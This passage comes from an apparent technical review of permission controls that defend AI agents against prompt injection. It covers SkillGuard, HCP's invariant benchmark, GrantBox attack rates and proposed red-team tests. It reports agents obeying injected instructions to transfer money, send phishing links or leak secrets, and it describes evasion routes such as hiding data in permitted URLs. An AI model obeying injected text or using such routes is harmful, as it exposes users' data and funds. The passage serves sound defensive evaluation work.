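Codex gained the most protection from SkillGuard and was the only agent to complete fewer tasks with it, falling from 40 of 41 to 32. A user who loses one task in five may well switch the protection off, so Pan and colleagues understate the loss when they call it a slight decrease. They suggest that the manifests sometimes left out a permission that legitimate tasks needed. All three agents presumably ran under the same manifests, so Codex may do the work in ways that the manifest writers didn't foresee.

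Some of the eight lost tasks may instead have failed because Codex got stuck on the attacker's step. Codex tends to try another way after a refusal, and Pan and colleagues measured task completion only in runs that contained a contextual attack. Running the safe versions of the skills with and without SkillGuard would separate the two explanations, but the paper includes no such comparison.

Pan and colleagues based honest manifests on the safe skills and approved every declared request. The attacks that got through typically stayed within the declared rights, as the email-forwarding and word-replacement attacks did. The manifests contain 171 entries, an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 manifests for the 50 cases. Several cases probably share a skill, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 50 separate skills would provide. Pan and colleagues left out the largest commercial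 models because of their cost.

### The HCP benchmark

Liu took the model out of the main test. A script issues the attacker's request every time, as though the agent had already obeyed. HCP should then enforce eight rules, which Liu calls invariants because they have to hold whatever the model does:

1. A tool's description can't give anyone a right.
2. A user's approval can't replace a missing grant.
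3. The check uses the resource that the call will really touch, whatever the caller names.
4. Nobody can use another caller's rights or stored data unless a grant delegates them.
5. A grant covers a stated action and resource, and it stops working when it expires or somebody withdraws it.
6. Stored data can pass through HCP's transfer function only to a destination that accepts that kind of data.
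7. Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. An approval works once, for the request it belongs to.

The benchmark has 18 attacks on these rules and 25 legitimate workflows. Liu ran all 43 under five configurations:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only, with no checks on what a call does | 18 | 25 |
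| Ownership checks, advisory scanning and prompts, with prompts approved | 11 | 24 |
| The same, with every high-risk prompt declined | 3, and 1 inconclusive | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Separate gateway with the same eight rules | 0 | 25 |

The second and third rows show that prompts achieve little without grants. If the user always agrees, 11 attacks succeed, and if the user always declines, 11 legitimate workflows fail. The perfect scores for HCP and the gateway are less informative because Liu built the attacks around the rules that both programs enforce. The scores show that the checks work as specified, but not how HCP would do against someone else's attacks.

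To test whether the benchmark's 43 cases would detect a missing check, Liu made 16 copies of HCP, removed one check from each, and reran all the cases. Removing the check that compares a call with the grants let six more attacks through. But seven of the 16 removals let no additional attacks through, including removal of the check on which resource a call really touches. Additional tests, each aimed at a single check, detected six of those seven. The seventh was the removal of logging, which changes only the records. A team can test its converter the same way by switching off one limit at a time. If every test still passes with a limit off, the table needs another row.

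Liu then tested real models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated email, travel, banking and messaging services. HCP and the gateway allowed every reading tool, but only the changes made in the benchmark's reference solution. With no controls, deepseek-v4-pro carried out four of the attackers' goals, such as transferring money to the attacker and sending a colleague a phishing link. With controls, it still attempted harmful calls, but the gateway blocked all seven and HCP blocked all three. The attack text reached the other model, gpt-6.1-sol, in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never acted on it, so the controls had no harmful calls to block.

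Agents also completed fewer tasks with such exact grants. In a second study with 24 new tasks and three other models, the agents completed 68 of 69 scored sessions without attacks or controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. Liu examined 241 refused writes from the two studies. In 219, the agent had asked for something substantively different from the reference solution, such as another date. Only one refused write was equivalent to it. More forgiving rules about format would not have changed any of these refusals. The reference solution is only one acceptable way to do a task, though, and Liu calls grants taken from it an idealized input. A user who writes grants beforehand won't know every date and title the agent will need.

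Another experiment sent prescribed calls to real MCP servers under 132 combinations of workflow and control. It showed the same weakness as the AgentBound tests. Both HCP and the gateway refused a write to a file that no grant covered, but they let a secret go to a permitted file or web address when the agent passed it as ordinary input. Other controls stopped more:

| Control | Secret passed to a permitted destination | Unrelated note sent after reading a secret | Secret with a wrong label |
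|---|---|---|---|
| Grants checked call by call | Leaked | Sent | Leaked |
| A budget for the whole session, as in ChainCaps | Blocked | Refused | Leaked |
| Handles, so that the agent never sees the text | Blocked | Sent | Leaked |

Handles did best, but they couldn't help when the agent already had the secret from another source. In the last column, every control accepted the label and released the secret, which is a risk for any team that relies on labels.

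### How often agents misuse the rights they have

Permission models matter less if agents rarely misuse their rights. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do so without any defence in place. Its test system, GrantBox, connects an agent to ten working MCP servers with 122 tools that manage cloud machines, databases, email, files and other resources. The servers run in a container that the researchers can reset after a damaging attack.

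A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. It added a plausible reason to each malicious request, and the system inserted the combined text into the agent's work as though it came from outside content. The researchers randomly drew five attacks for each ordinary request, giving 500 cases per model in each of two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chooses each tool after seeing the previous result. In planning mode, it writes a complete plan first.

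| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step by step | Attacks that succeeded, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.8%. Writing a plan first helped three of the four models, probably because the plan kept them on the user's task, but most attacks still succeeded. The models were somewhat more careful with destructive requests and often asked for confirmation first. They were easiest to mislead into tampering with a workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks.

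These rates are far from Liu's result for gpt-6.1-sol, which never acted on an attack. The two studies can't be ranked, because they used different models and attack texts, placed the texts differently, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether an attack had succeeded. Together, though, the studies are a good argument for limits outside the model. An operator can't easily predict whether a particular agent will follow a particular text, but a missing right blocks the action either way.

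### What each design can show

The percentages in these studies have different meanings, because each study fixes some part of the problem and varies another:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The converter's test table | Whether enforcement matches the rights granted | Whether those rights are narrow enough |
| *AgentBound* on malicious servers | Which known attacks need a right that the server lacks | How often agents follow them, and the effect on ordinary work |
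| SkillGuard with three agents | How much enforcement reduces attacks that agents really carry out | Manifests by dishonest authors, and the cost without an attack |
| HCP's scripted benchmark | Whether each check works even if the agent obeys an attacker | Attacks outside the eight rules, and hostile adapters |
| GrantBox | How often agents misuse rights they hold | Whether any permission model would help |

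HCP blocked all 18 attacks in its test, while SkillGuard let through 58 of 300, but these results don't show that HCP is safer. SkillGuard faced attacks from an outside benchmark, in skills that had broad rights for legitimate reasons. Each attack in HCP's test broke a rule that HCP enforces. No study has yet run both systems on the same attacks.

### Dishonest manifests

In all three tests of permission models, an honest party described what the component needs. An attacker who publishes a component also writes its manifest, so these tests don't cover the case that default-deny for third-party components most needs to handle.

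The missing test would be easy to build. A researcher could take the 50 SkillInject cases, add the rights each attack needs to its manifest with a plausible explanation, and have real users decide on each request in place of the automatic rule. The test would measure how many users refuse the extra rights. It would also need a comparison group of honest manifests with unusual but necessary requests, because otherwise people who refuse everything would appear to be good at spotting attacks. Teams can't leave the problem to install-time scanners, because attackers can evade them by disguising a skill's harmful parts, as Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports.

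### Attackers who adapt

SkillGuard's tests used a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to get past it, but a real attacker can try another method after a refusal. An attacker who knew that SkillGuard inspects scripts for undeclared rights could drop the fake backup and instead put the document's text into the URL of a web page that the skill is already allowed to fetch.

Liu's second study with live models included an attacker that learns, a language model that read the transcript of a failed attack and wrote one improved version. None of the three models tested attempted the attacker's goal in any of the 209 conclusive trials, even without controls. That reflects well on those models, but the controls had no attack to stop, so the experiment couldn't show whether a persistent attacker would find a gap in the controls.

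A better test would skip persuading the agent and assume that it obeys. The tester would give an outsider control of the agent's tool calls, explain the permission rules, and allow many attempts, with refusals visible to the outsider. For the documentation pipeline, the team could place a unique made-up phrase in the unreleased roadmap and another in the user's login key file. The outsider would write the fetched page and the converter's script, and have a day to make either phrase appear on the public site or on their own server. If one appears, the team has found a route that its test table missed.
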